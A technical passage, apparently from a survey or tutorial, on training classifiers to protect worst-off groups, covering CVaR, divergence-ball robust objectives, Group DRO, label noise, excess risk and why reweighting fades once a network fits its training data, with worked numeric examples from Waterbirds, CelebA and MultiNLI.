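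The main difficulty in estimating the worst-case loss is obtaining group labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) kept group labels for only about a tenth of the training data, which left 508 labelled images in Waterbirds, 5 of them in the smallest group. Group DRO trained on only the labelled images reached 44% accuracy on the minority group, compared with 60% for ERM on all the images and 83% for Group DRO with every label.

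Their own method keeps the unlabelled images and takes a second maximum, over ways of assigning those images to groups. The assignments must agree with the known labels and roughly match the estimated group shares. If the true assignment is among those allowed, the result can't be lower than the true group maximum. Minority accuracy was 65% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits classified by hair colour, it was 49%, compared with 45% for ERM and 80% for Group DRO with every label. A few group labels therefore recovered only a small part of the gain from full labelling.

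### The mean of the highest losses

CVaR needs no group labels. For a fraction β of n examples, it has two equivalent forms:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(\theta) = \max_{\substack{q_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i q_i = 1 \\ q_i \le 1/(\beta n)}} \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \;=\; \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\beta n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0) \right\}.$$

The first form distributes a total weight of 1 over the examples, with a cap on each example's weight, to make the weighted loss as high as possible. The second replaces the search over weights with a threshold η, so training can minimise over η and the model's parameters together.

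Ten examples with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.5 have an average loss of 0.60. With β = 0.2, the cap on each example's weight is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5, so the two highest losses get half the weight each and CVaR is 2.0. The threshold form gives the same value at η = 1, since 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 2.0. At w = 0.2, the mixed objective is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.88. It gives each of the two hard examples a weight of 0.18 and each of the others 0.08, compared with 0.10 for every example under ERM. As w approaches 1, the examples outside the tail lose all influence on the next step, but they can enter the tail later if their losses rise.

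β should be near the share of the smallest group. CVaR is the mean loss over the worst fraction β of examples, so no group with at least that share of the data can have a higher mean loss. Setting β at or below the smallest group's share therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-group loss even when the groups are unknown, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO*. If β is too large, the bound fails. In the example, β = 0.5 gives a CVaR of 1.06, but a group made up of the two hardest examples has a mean loss of 2.0. The bound still holds when β is too small, but it is loose, and individual examples dominate the objective.

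Values of β tuned on real data don't follow this rule closely. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) chose β by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The chosen β was 0.0085 on CelebA, close to the worst group's share of 0.9%. It was 0.2 on Waterbirds, about 17 times the smallest group's share, and 0.5 on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the worst group's share was 1%. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, β is too large for CVaR to bound the worst-group loss.

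CVaR improved worst-group accuracy over ERM more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with ERM, 75.9% with CVaR and 91.4% with Group DRO. On CelebA, it rose from 47.2% with ERM to 64.4% with CVaR, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%.

Liu and colleagues also looked at which examples were in the tail. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the tail, and at some points in training it included only about 20% of them. On CelebA, the worst group made up a larger share of the tail, but the tail was so small that it held just 13% of that group. Their own method, JTT, uses a fixed list instead. It trains an ordinary model for a while, lists the training examples that model misclassifies, and trains a second model with each listed example counted u times. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and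 the second model's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%. When they recomputed the list every 10 epochs, which makes the method more like CVaR, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

JTT's objective is also a mixture of the kind this notation describes. If a share e of the data is on the list, then up to a constant factor it equals

$$(1-w)\hat R + w R_{\text{list}}, \qquad w = \frac{(u-1)e}{1+(u-1)e},$$

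where R_list is the mean loss over the listed examples. The reported figures imply a list of about 257 images, or 5.4% of Waterbirds, so u = 20 would correspond to w ≈ 0.5.

### The highest loss of any single example

At β = 1/n, the cap on each weight is 1 and CVaR becomes the highest single loss. For the ten examples, this loss is 2.5, and w = 0.2 gives the hardest example a weight of 0.28. On Waterbirds, the same w would give one image about 1,200 times the weight of any other. As w rises, training focuses more on whichever example currently has the highest loss, regardless of why that loss is high.

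Taking the maximum loss within each batch is a milder objective than taking it over the whole dataset. In a random batch of 128, the image with the highest loss ranks on average about 0.8% from the top of the dataset, so the batch size acts as a hidden β. Changing the batch size during a sweep over w therefore changes the objective too. A single-example term can also be added to a group term. Chen and colleagues do this for toxic comments, using a contamination term to cover shifts that the group labels miss.

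### The worst distribution within a given distance

CVaR limits how much weight any one example can have. A divergence ball limits the total departure from equal weights instead. The chi-squared version requires

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (nq_i - 1)^2 \le \rho ,$$

and its worst-case weights are proportional to max(ℓ_i − η, 0), so they grow linearly above a threshold. With a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, they are proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), the same exponential weighting as before but applied to examples instead of groups. Neither version needs group labels, but both need a radius ρ.

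One way to choose ρ is to make the ball just large enough to contain every subpopulation with a share of at least β. For chi-squared the radius is (1/β − 1)/2, because a cap of 1/β on nq_i keeps the mean of (nq_i)² at or below 1/β. For Kullback–Leibler it is log(1/β). At β = 0.2 these come to 2 and 1.61, and the ten losses then give:

| Worst-case term | Its value | Weight on loss 2.5 | Weight on loss 1.5 | Mixed objective at w = 0.2 |
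|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| CVaR, β = 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 2 | 2.08 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Kullback–Leibler, ρ = 1.61 | 2.26 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Single worst example | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The weights shown are those within the worst-case term. The three middle rows all protect the same subpopulations, but the Kullback–Leibler version comes close to training on one example. Raising w shifts training much more towards the examples with extreme losses with the Kullback–Leibler version than with CVaR.

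Zhai and colleagues use a larger chi-squared radius, (1/β − 1)²/2, which is much more than they need to prove that the chi-squared risk is at least as high as CVaR. For the smallest Waterbirds group, it is about 3,580, compared with about 42 for the smaller radius. A distribution with all its weight on one of the 4,795 training images is only (n − 1)/2 = 2,397 away from the training distribution, so on the full training set the larger radius reduces the objective to the loss on the single worst image.

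For a Wasserstein ball, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use a known identity for linear models with losses such as the logistic loss. If labels stay fixed, ρ limits the average distance that inputs move, and ζ is the steepest slope of the loss, then the worst-case loss is R̂ + ρζ‖θ‖. Put into the mixed objective, this gives

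$$(1-w)\hat R + w\left(\hat R + \rho\zeta\lVert\theta\rVert\right) = \hat R + w\rho\zeta\lVert\theta\rVert .$$

Only the product wρ matters, so a grid over both w and ρ would repeat many runs. Raising w only shrinks the coefficients. The identity is exact for a linear classifier on frozen features but not for a fully fine-tuned network. With squared loss, the same worst case is infinite, because moving a share δ of the data by a distance ρ/δ uses the whole budget but adds roughly ρ²/δ to the loss, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

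### A stand-in for domains that are not in the data

None of these estimates uses information about a domain that has contributed no examples. Li, Xie and colleagues take that information from text descriptions of each class's defining features. Unlabelled inputs from the target domain, if available, can also supply part of it. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses them to estimate the target's input distribution and takes the worst case only over how labels depend on inputs.

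Raising w pushes the model to do well on the proxy. This helps in a new camera location or an unfamiliar style of drawing only to the extent that the proxy loss rises and falls with the loss there. With CVaR, a developer can prove a bound for any sufficiently large subpopulation of the training data, but a bound for unseen domains requires further assumptions about how those domains relate to the proxy.

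### Wrong labels fill the tail

A model that has learned its task should give a high loss to a duck labelled "landbird", but training on the worst-case term pushes the model to lower that loss. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the mislabelled examples can fill up to ε/β of the tail. If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 48 images would be mislabelled, and they could fill most of a tail the size of the smallest group, which has 56 images. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues ended up with a much larger β than the theory recommends.

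When some labels are wrong, raising w can make the classifier less confident. Suppose a random tenth of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, and the model gives probability p to the true class of every image. ERM sets p = 0.9. For p above 0.5, the tail at β = 0.1 consists entirely of the wrong labels, each with loss −log(1 − p), and the mixed objective is minimized at p = 0.9(1 − w). This gives p = 0.72 at w = 0.2, and from w = 4/9 upwards p stays at 0.5, which is no better than chance.

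Group labels offer limited protection against this because in Waterbirds the class label is part of the group definition. According to Liu and colleagues, waterbirds are 23% of the training set, which leaves about 3,700 landbirds, most of them on land. If 1% of the landbirds were mislabeled as waterbirds, most of those 37 or so images would be assigned to the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and make up more than a third of it.

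Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of outliers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small network on 5,049 examples with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. Both robust methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training while the robust losses fell steadily. The researchers then removed 1,000 examples in five rounds, each time training an ERM model and dropping the 200 examples with the highest loss. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both robust methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, ERM got slightly worse and both robust methods got much worse.

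The label-flipping experiment is stronger evidence than the removal experiment, because removing the hardest fifth of a dataset also removes correctly labelled examples that are hard to predict, and reoffending is hard to predict. Still, the two experiments agree, and it is easy to check whether the loss falls while accuracy jumps around.

Their remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each batch, drops the highest fraction ε and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. With the ten losses, ε = 0.1 drops the 2.5, and CVaR at β = 0.2 falls from 2.0 over all ten to 1.10 over the remaining nine. The user has to choose ε at or above the true noise level, which is usually unknown. If ε is also above the share of the smallest group, DORO can drop that whole group. The number of dropped examples is εn rounded down, so ε = 0.01 drops nothing from a batch of 64. In a mixed objective, the average term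 can keep the dropped examples at weight (1 − w)/n, which limits the harm when one of them is a real waterbird on land.

Later papers have tried to give this approach stronger theoretical guarantees. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same trimming to a smoother robust criterion and proves convergence, provided that filtering can remove the outliers' destabilising effect as the dataset grows. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas object that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to get close to the minimum of its own objective.

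They also criticise outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, which lets the worst-case distribution ignore a share ε of the training data. As the radius shrinks to zero, the method becomes a form of CVaR that ignores the examples with the *lowest* losses. Applied to the ten losses with ε = 0.1, it would drop a 0.1 and keep the 2.5, even though a method meant to handle wrong labels should drop the highest losses.

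Their alternative treats corruption of the training data and shift at test time as separate problems. It keeps the Wasserstein penalty for the shift. To handle the corruption, it replaces the ordinary average over the data with an outlier-resistant estimate at each parameter update. The bound on the error in the objective is then proportional to √ε, where ε is the corrupted share of the data, so cutting that share from 4% to 1% halves the bound. The guarantee covers linear models with convex losses of limited slope, so it could apply to a linear classifier on a frozen image encoder but not to full fine-tuning.

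*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) obtains a similar rate for CVaR by truncating losses at a level B and taking a median over blocks of data. Corrupted examples can then shift the estimate by an amount proportional to εB. Lowering B reduces this shift but also cuts off more of the genuine tail. The best choice of B gives an error proportional to ε^(k/(1+k)), where k is larger when extreme losses are rarer. When k = 1, the error is again proportional to √ε.

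Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, change the uncertainty set. They allow the worst-case subpopulation to depend on the inputs but not on the labels, which amounts to taking CVaR, across inputs, of the *expected* loss at each input. In the example with one wrong label in ten, every image has the same expected loss, so this version leaves p at 0.9 for every w. The expected loss is hard to estimate from one label per image. They assume that it varies smoothly with the input, and their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows, although their method did better in experiments than the guarantee suggests.

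### Noise that no model can remove

A group whose loss stays high whatever the model does can make the worst-case term useless, as the third group with random labels did in the two-group example. Blurred photographs from one camera could have the same effect even if their labels were perfect. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the effect on model choice with two sources of data. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to predict the mean under squared loss, and the only predictions allowed are 0.3 and 0.6.

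| Prediction | Loss, constant source | Loss, coin | Excess, constant source | Excess, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Worst-case training selects 0.6 over 0.3 because its highest loss is lower (0.26 compared with 0.29), even though 0.6 is a very poor estimate for the constant source. Almost all of the coin's loss is noise that no prediction can remove. When the two sources are equally common, the mixed objective selects 0.3 for w below 0.75 and 0.6 for w above it.

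The remedy is to subtract the lowest loss that any available model could reach on each group:

$$\max_g \left[ R_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} R_g(\theta') \right].$$

The quantity in brackets is the excess risk. Its maximum is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so the choice is reversed. If excess risk is used as the worst-case term, raising w pushes the model towards the group with the most room for improvement. This would also fix the two-group example, because the noisy group's excess risk is close to zero and the minority becomes the worst group again.

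Minimizing worst-case excess risk can also lead to a bad choice of model. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models whose losses on two distributions are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (just over 0.5, 0.4). The third looks like the sensible choice, and it has the lowest worst-case loss. But the second has the lowest worst-case excess risk, because the first model's zero loss sets the benchmark on the first distribution, where the second model is slightly better than the third. A model that has overfitted one group can set a benchmark like this.

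The best attainable loss must also be estimated. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) does this with one extra optimisation per group. For fine-tuning, this could mean a separate run per group, and a large network can fit 56 images perfectly, noise included. The subtracted loss would then be near zero, and the objective would revert to the plain group maximum. Measuring the best loss on held-out images would avoid this, if the group has enough of them. Excess risk is convex in the group mixture, so its maximum over all mixtures is at a single group, and checking each group is enough. But if prior knowledge restricts the mixtures in more complicated ways, finding the maximum becomes NP-hard, as shown in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which uses a reward-based objective instead.

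He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, avoid the extra runs by estimating excess risk during training. Near a minimum, it is roughly ½gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which they approximate from past gradients. They tested this on networks trained for several tasks at once, which is similar to training on several groups. When 80% of the labels for one of two digit-recognition tasks were replaced with random ones, Group DRO quickly moved most of the weight to the noisy task and accuracy on the clean task dropped, while their method put most of the weight on the clean task. Equal weights also did well on the digits, but most of the adaptive methods beat them under noise on Office-Home, a harder image dataset. Setting the weights using clean validation data didn't solve the problem, because the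 training labels were still noisy.

### Groups that are missing from the training set

The worst-group loss puts no limit on the loss for images outside the training groups, such as the duck in snow, and cleaning the labels or subtracting the noise doesn't change that. Lokhande and colleagues point out that group-robust methods assume the same groups appear in training and testing, whereas methods for unseen domains do not. CVaR can find an unlabelled group only if the training set contains images of it. The training logs won't show the problem either, since the loss may be falling for every group they cover. A developer with several training domains can leave one out of training and log its loss separately, which at least gives a warning for similar domains.

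| Worst-case term | Data needed | Main failure | Sign in the training logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group maximum | A group label for every example | A noisy group stays worst; missing groups have no protection | One group keeps most of the weight while its loss stays flat and other groups get worse; no sign for missing groups |
| Group maximum of excess risk | Group labels and each group's best attainable loss | An overfitted or badly estimated baseline | Subtracted losses near zero, or a different worst group whenever the baseline is re-estimated |
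| CVaR | Losses and a fraction β | Wrong labels fill the tail | The tail loss falls steadily while validation accuracy jumps |
| Single-example maximum | Losses only | One bad label dominates | The same few examples have the highest loss epoch after epoch |
| Chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler ball | Losses and a radius ρ | Outliers take most of the weight, and too large a radius leaves one example | The effective number of examples, 1/Σq_i², is close to 1 |
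| Wasserstein ball | A distance between inputs and a radius ρ | Shrinks the model without helping a weak group | Parameter norms fall while the losses of all groups rise together |
| Proxy for unseen domains | Outside knowledge, such as text descriptions | The proxy does not follow the loss in real new domains | The proxy loss falls while the loss on a left-out domain does not |

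## Training so that the weight has an effect

A developer gets the same model at every value of w when the network can fit every group in the training data and trains long enough to do so. This happens even if the developer has written the mixed objective correctly and estimated its worst-case term well.

### Group DRO with the average added

The obvious way to train on a worst group is to find the group with the highest loss in each batch and update on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Group DRO instead keeps a running weight q_g for each of the m groups:

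1. Start from the pre-trained parameters θ and equal group weights, q_g = 1/m.
2. Pick a group at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a step size. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on θ for the same example, scaled by the group's new weight.
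5. Go back to step 2.

In practice, each step uses a batch instead of a single example, and each group's weight grows with its mean loss in the batch. The extra work adds less than 5% to the running time. For convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and the lowest attainable value shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T steps, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. Nobody has proved a similar guarantee for neural networks.

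Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with pure worst-group training and did not try mixtures. Adding the average is simple, though. If p_g is group g's share of the data, its mean loss enters the gradient with weight

$$a_g = (1-w)\,p_g + w\,q_g .$$

Suppose a majority group has 90% of the data and a loss of 0.2, and a minority group has 10% and a loss of 1.0. Both start with q = 0.5, and η = 0.5. The multipliers are exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105 and exp(0.5) ≈ 1.649, so after rescaling the group weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. With w = 0.5, the gradient weights are 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.40 ≈ 0.65 for the majority and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.60 ≈ 0.35 for the minority. If the losses stayed the same, the minority's q would reach 0.98 after ten updates. Its gradient weight would level off at 0.55, because the average term always gives the majority a weight of 0.45.

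The convergence guarantee carries over to the mixture because the mixed objective equals the maximum over g of (1 − w)R̂ + wR_g, which is Group DRO with each group mixed with the whole dataset. Applying Group DRO directly to these mixed groups puts w into the exponent, as exp(ηwR_g). At w = 0.1, the update above would then move the group weights only to 0.49 and 0.51. Leaving w out of the exponent doesn't change the solution of the convex problem, but it changes how fast q moves, so comparisons between small and large values of w can depend on which version the code uses.

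### Why every weight can give the same model

If some setting of the parameters brings every group's training loss to zero, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both zero. Since losses can't be negative, those parameters minimise the mixed objective at every weight w from 0 to 1. The earlier one-parameter example had no such solution, because the majority's loss was lowest at θ = 0 and the minority's at θ = 1. A large network may have a great many such solutions, and the mixed objective is zero at all of them, so it can't be used to choose between them.

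The weight can still change how soon training gets there. Take a linear model with squared loss and one example per group, whose inputs are perpendicular unit vectors. At a learning rate of 1, each step multiplies a group's error by 1 − a_g. After 10 steps, 35% of the minority's initial error remains with ERM's weight of 0.1, and 1.3% remains with a fixed weight of 0.35, as in the update above. After 100 steps, less than 0.01% remains in both cases, and the two models are practically identical.

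They are identical because each gradient descent update to a linear model adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights are. If the model has more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable set of parameters fits all the labels. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that any reweighting scheme whose training error goes to zero converges to those parameters, including schemes such as Group DRO that change the weights during training.

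For classification the argument ends differently, because cross-entropy approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. Their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalized this for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Zhai and colleagues extended it to changing weights, provided that no example's weight approaches zero. A mixed objective with w below 1 always meets that condition, because the average term gives each of the n examples a weight of at least (1 − w)/n.

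Zhai and colleagues also prove a version of this result for very wide networks trained on squared loss. As the width grows, the gap between the reweighted model's predictions and the ERM model's shrinks to zero. Penalising how far the parameters move changes this only if the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. If the penalised model still gets its training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by order √ε. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all reached the same linear model. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 made no difference, but with a coefficient of 10 the three methods reached different models.

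These proofs assume a linear model or an extremely wide network, trained for as long as necessary. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model for three epochs meets neither assumption very well, so experiments are needed to measure how close it gets to the solution the theory predicts.

### The effect of weights in trained networks

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested it on 5,000 small photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the ratio strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they found no clear relationship between the ratio and that number. For an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, while models that differed only in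 their random seed agreed 78% of the time. The 82% is based on majority votes over nine seeds, which smooth out some disagreement. The 4-point difference therefore means little, but even 256-fold weights seem to have mattered no more than the seed.

Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't restore the weight's effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. Removing images of one class did shift the predictions.

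Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss and the set of allowed models are convex, the worst-case solution sought by Group DRO also minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting of the data. In the one-parameter example, worst-case training gives θ = 0.5, which is what ERM would give if the two groups were equally large. Without convexity this can fail. They construct a case with two data points in which the worst-case solution has a highest loss of 0.6, while the model that minimises the weighted average has a highest loss of 1.0, whatever the weights.

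Their experiments compare ERM with Group DRO when the model fits its training data and when it doesn't. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pre-trained language model, on MultiNLI. In the first setting they trained to convergence with standard regularisation, for 300, 50 and 20 epochs respectively. In the second they raised the weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA. In the third they stopped early, after one epoch for the image models and three for BERT. All figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

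| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
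| | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The CelebA results closely match the theory. The two models had the same worst-group test accuracy, to one decimal place, when both fit the training set, but Group DRO was 49 to 63 points ahead when neither did. Its average test accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower on CelebA and slightly higher on Waterbirds with strong weight decay.

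Sagawa and colleagues conclude that unregularised Group DRO does no better than ERM, but their figures for Waterbirds show it 17 points ahead, even though both models reach perfect training accuracy. A model with perfect accuracy can still have nonzero loss, and a network can reach different solutions that both classify every training image correctly. A perfect fit therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that w has little effect on new images.

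The table also shows that regularisation made ERM *worse* for the worst group. On Waterbirds, its accuracy there fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with strong weight decay. Once the model can't fit everything, ERM gives up the small group first. Part of the huge gap between w = 0 and w = 1 in the regularised rows is therefore damage at w = 0. A fairer comparison lets each method have its best settings. When the researchers searched over weight decay and stopping time separately for each method, and over a group-size adjustment for Group DRO, the worst-group results were:

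| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The gains over ERM are still 11 to 41 points. Equal sampling, which amounts to a fixed weight for each group, achieves most of this gain on the image datasets but fails on MultiNLI, where, according to Sagawa and colleagues, it seems to overemphasise the rare group at the expense of the others. Unlike fixed weights, a mixture of average and worst-group loss can reduce the emphasis on a group once that group no longer has the highest loss.

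### Keeping the group losses apart in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are usually short, and this is probably the best reason to expect w to matter. BERT is the clearest case. After 3 epochs Group DRO was 12 points ahead of ERM on MultiNLI, and after 20 it was less than 1 point ahead. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases and found that models with extreme class weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, where the usual run is 3 or 4. (They used plain gradient descent instead of the usual Adam optimiser, so the number 100 may not transfer.)

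In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) derive when a simplified network learns to distinguish each group of classes. If majority classes have R times as many examples as minority classes, ordinary training learns to tell the minority classes apart about √R times later than the majority ones. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency brings the two times close together without changing where training ends up. In a small test on handwritten digits, with 100 images in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others, ordinary training separated the two minority classes at step 183. With reweighting, the network was improving evenly on all four classes by step 70.

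The number of epochs therefore changes the effect of a given w, so a sweep over w at 3 epochs may look quite different from one at 10. But none of these experiments trained on a mix of average and worst-group loss, so they don't show how the number of epochs changes the effect of a w between 0 and 1.

The evidence for weight decay is weaker. It worked on the two ResNet-50 tasks, but Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable (on Waterbirds, to a hundredth of its earlier value), so decay was not the only change. On BERT they tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10, and none raised worst-group accuracy above the result with no penalty. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the effect of their class weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They attribute this to weight decay stopping the parameters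 from growing towards the max-margin solution, which dropout does not do. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes sufficient regularisation as usually necessary for reweighting to have an effect in practice.

Byrd and Lipton ask how anyone should choose the decay coefficient if the effect of a weight depends on it. A result such as "w = 0.3 works best" holds for one amount of decay and may not hold for another. For fine-tuning, it also seems more natural to penalise distance from the pre-trained parameters, as in the theory of Zhai and colleagues, than distance from zero. The network experiments above used ordinary weight decay, so they don't test this.

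Training only the last layer limits what the model can fit in a different way, since the encoder stays frozen and a linear classifier has far fewer parameters. It also makes the problem convex, so the equivalence between worst-case and reweighted solutions applies. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study two classes when the number of features d is smaller than the number of examples n. Under squared loss and simple assumptions about the features, they derive the factor by which to multiply the minority's loss so that both classes have the same test error:

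$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{d/n}{2\pi_+ - d/n},$$

where π₊ is the minority's share and π₋ the majority's. The first term is the textbook answer, the ratio of the two shares. With a minority share of 0.2 and five examples per feature, the textbook factor is 4 and the corrected one is 7. Converted to a mixing weight, for a minority that stays the worst group throughout, these are w ≈ 0.38 and w ≈ 0.55. So the right weight depends on how much data there is, and the less data, the more weight the minority needs. If d/n is above twice the minority share, no finite factor equalises the errors.

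Tests on celebrity portraits and on photographs of aeroplanes and trucks agreed with the trend, and the corrected factor gave clearly more balanced results with only 20 retraining images. To apply the formula, Stromberg and colleagues had to replace the number of features with an "effective" number, 3 for the portraits and 2 for the vehicles, which they found by a method they call rather heuristic. They weighted classes rather than groups and used a fixed factor instead of a maximum.

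Freezing the encoder does not by itself protect a small group. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained last layers on held-out data and found no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but much better worst-group accuracy when it was better balanced. They also found that the retrained classifier approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, which suggests that ordinary training runs end well before the weights stop having an effect.

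Held-out data may also be important because a model that already fits its training set has small losses there, which leaves Group DRO little loss to reduce if it starts from such a model on the same data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) applied Group DRO to image classifiers that had already learned a misleading clue, with very few minority examples to correct them. Methods that use explanations of the model's predictions generally did better than Group DRO and the other baseline. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, and small initial losses are only one possible explanation.

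### Small batches and small groups

Random batches often contain no examples from a small group, especially when the batches are small. With a batch size of 32, which is common for language models, 69% of Waterbirds batches would contain no waterbirds on land, and most of the rest would contain only one.

Drawing equally from every group, as in step 2 of the algorithm, solves this. But the plain mean over a balanced batch no longer estimates the average loss, because waterbirds on land now make up a quarter of the batch. If a mixed objective uses this mean as its average term, setting w = 0 trains on equally weighted groups, and the result is mislabeled as ERM. Computing a mean for each group and combining these means with the weights a_g gives the correct estimate of the average loss.

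The step size η controls how much one unusual batch can change the group weights. A single image with a loss of 3 multiplies its group's weight by 4.5 when η = 0.5 and by 1.03 when η = 0.01. Small steps keep the weights steadier, but they may be too slow for a short run. With two groups and a loss gap of 0.8, η = 0.01 needs about 275 updates to move the higher-loss group's q from 0.5 to 0.9, which is more than 7 epochs of Waterbirds at batch size 128. After one epoch, q would be about 0.57, so "pure worst-case training" would in effect be training on two nearly equally weighted groups.

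Noise of this kind may be why Group DRO sometimes hurts performance. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, standard Group DRO lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, by an average of 1.9 points for main categories and 1.6 for subcategories. They attribute this partly to batches that contain few of the groups. Their own variant uses a running average of each group's loss and raises the weight of hard groups without lowering that of easy ones. Its average F1 was 2.2 points higher than that of standard Group DRO, but the variant changes several parts of the algorithm, so the gain can't be attributed to less noise alone. A mixed objective also protects easy groups, though less fully, by keeping each group's weight from falling below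 (1 − w)p_g.

Small groups also overfit more. In the Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore don't mean equal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\max_g \left[\hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right].$$

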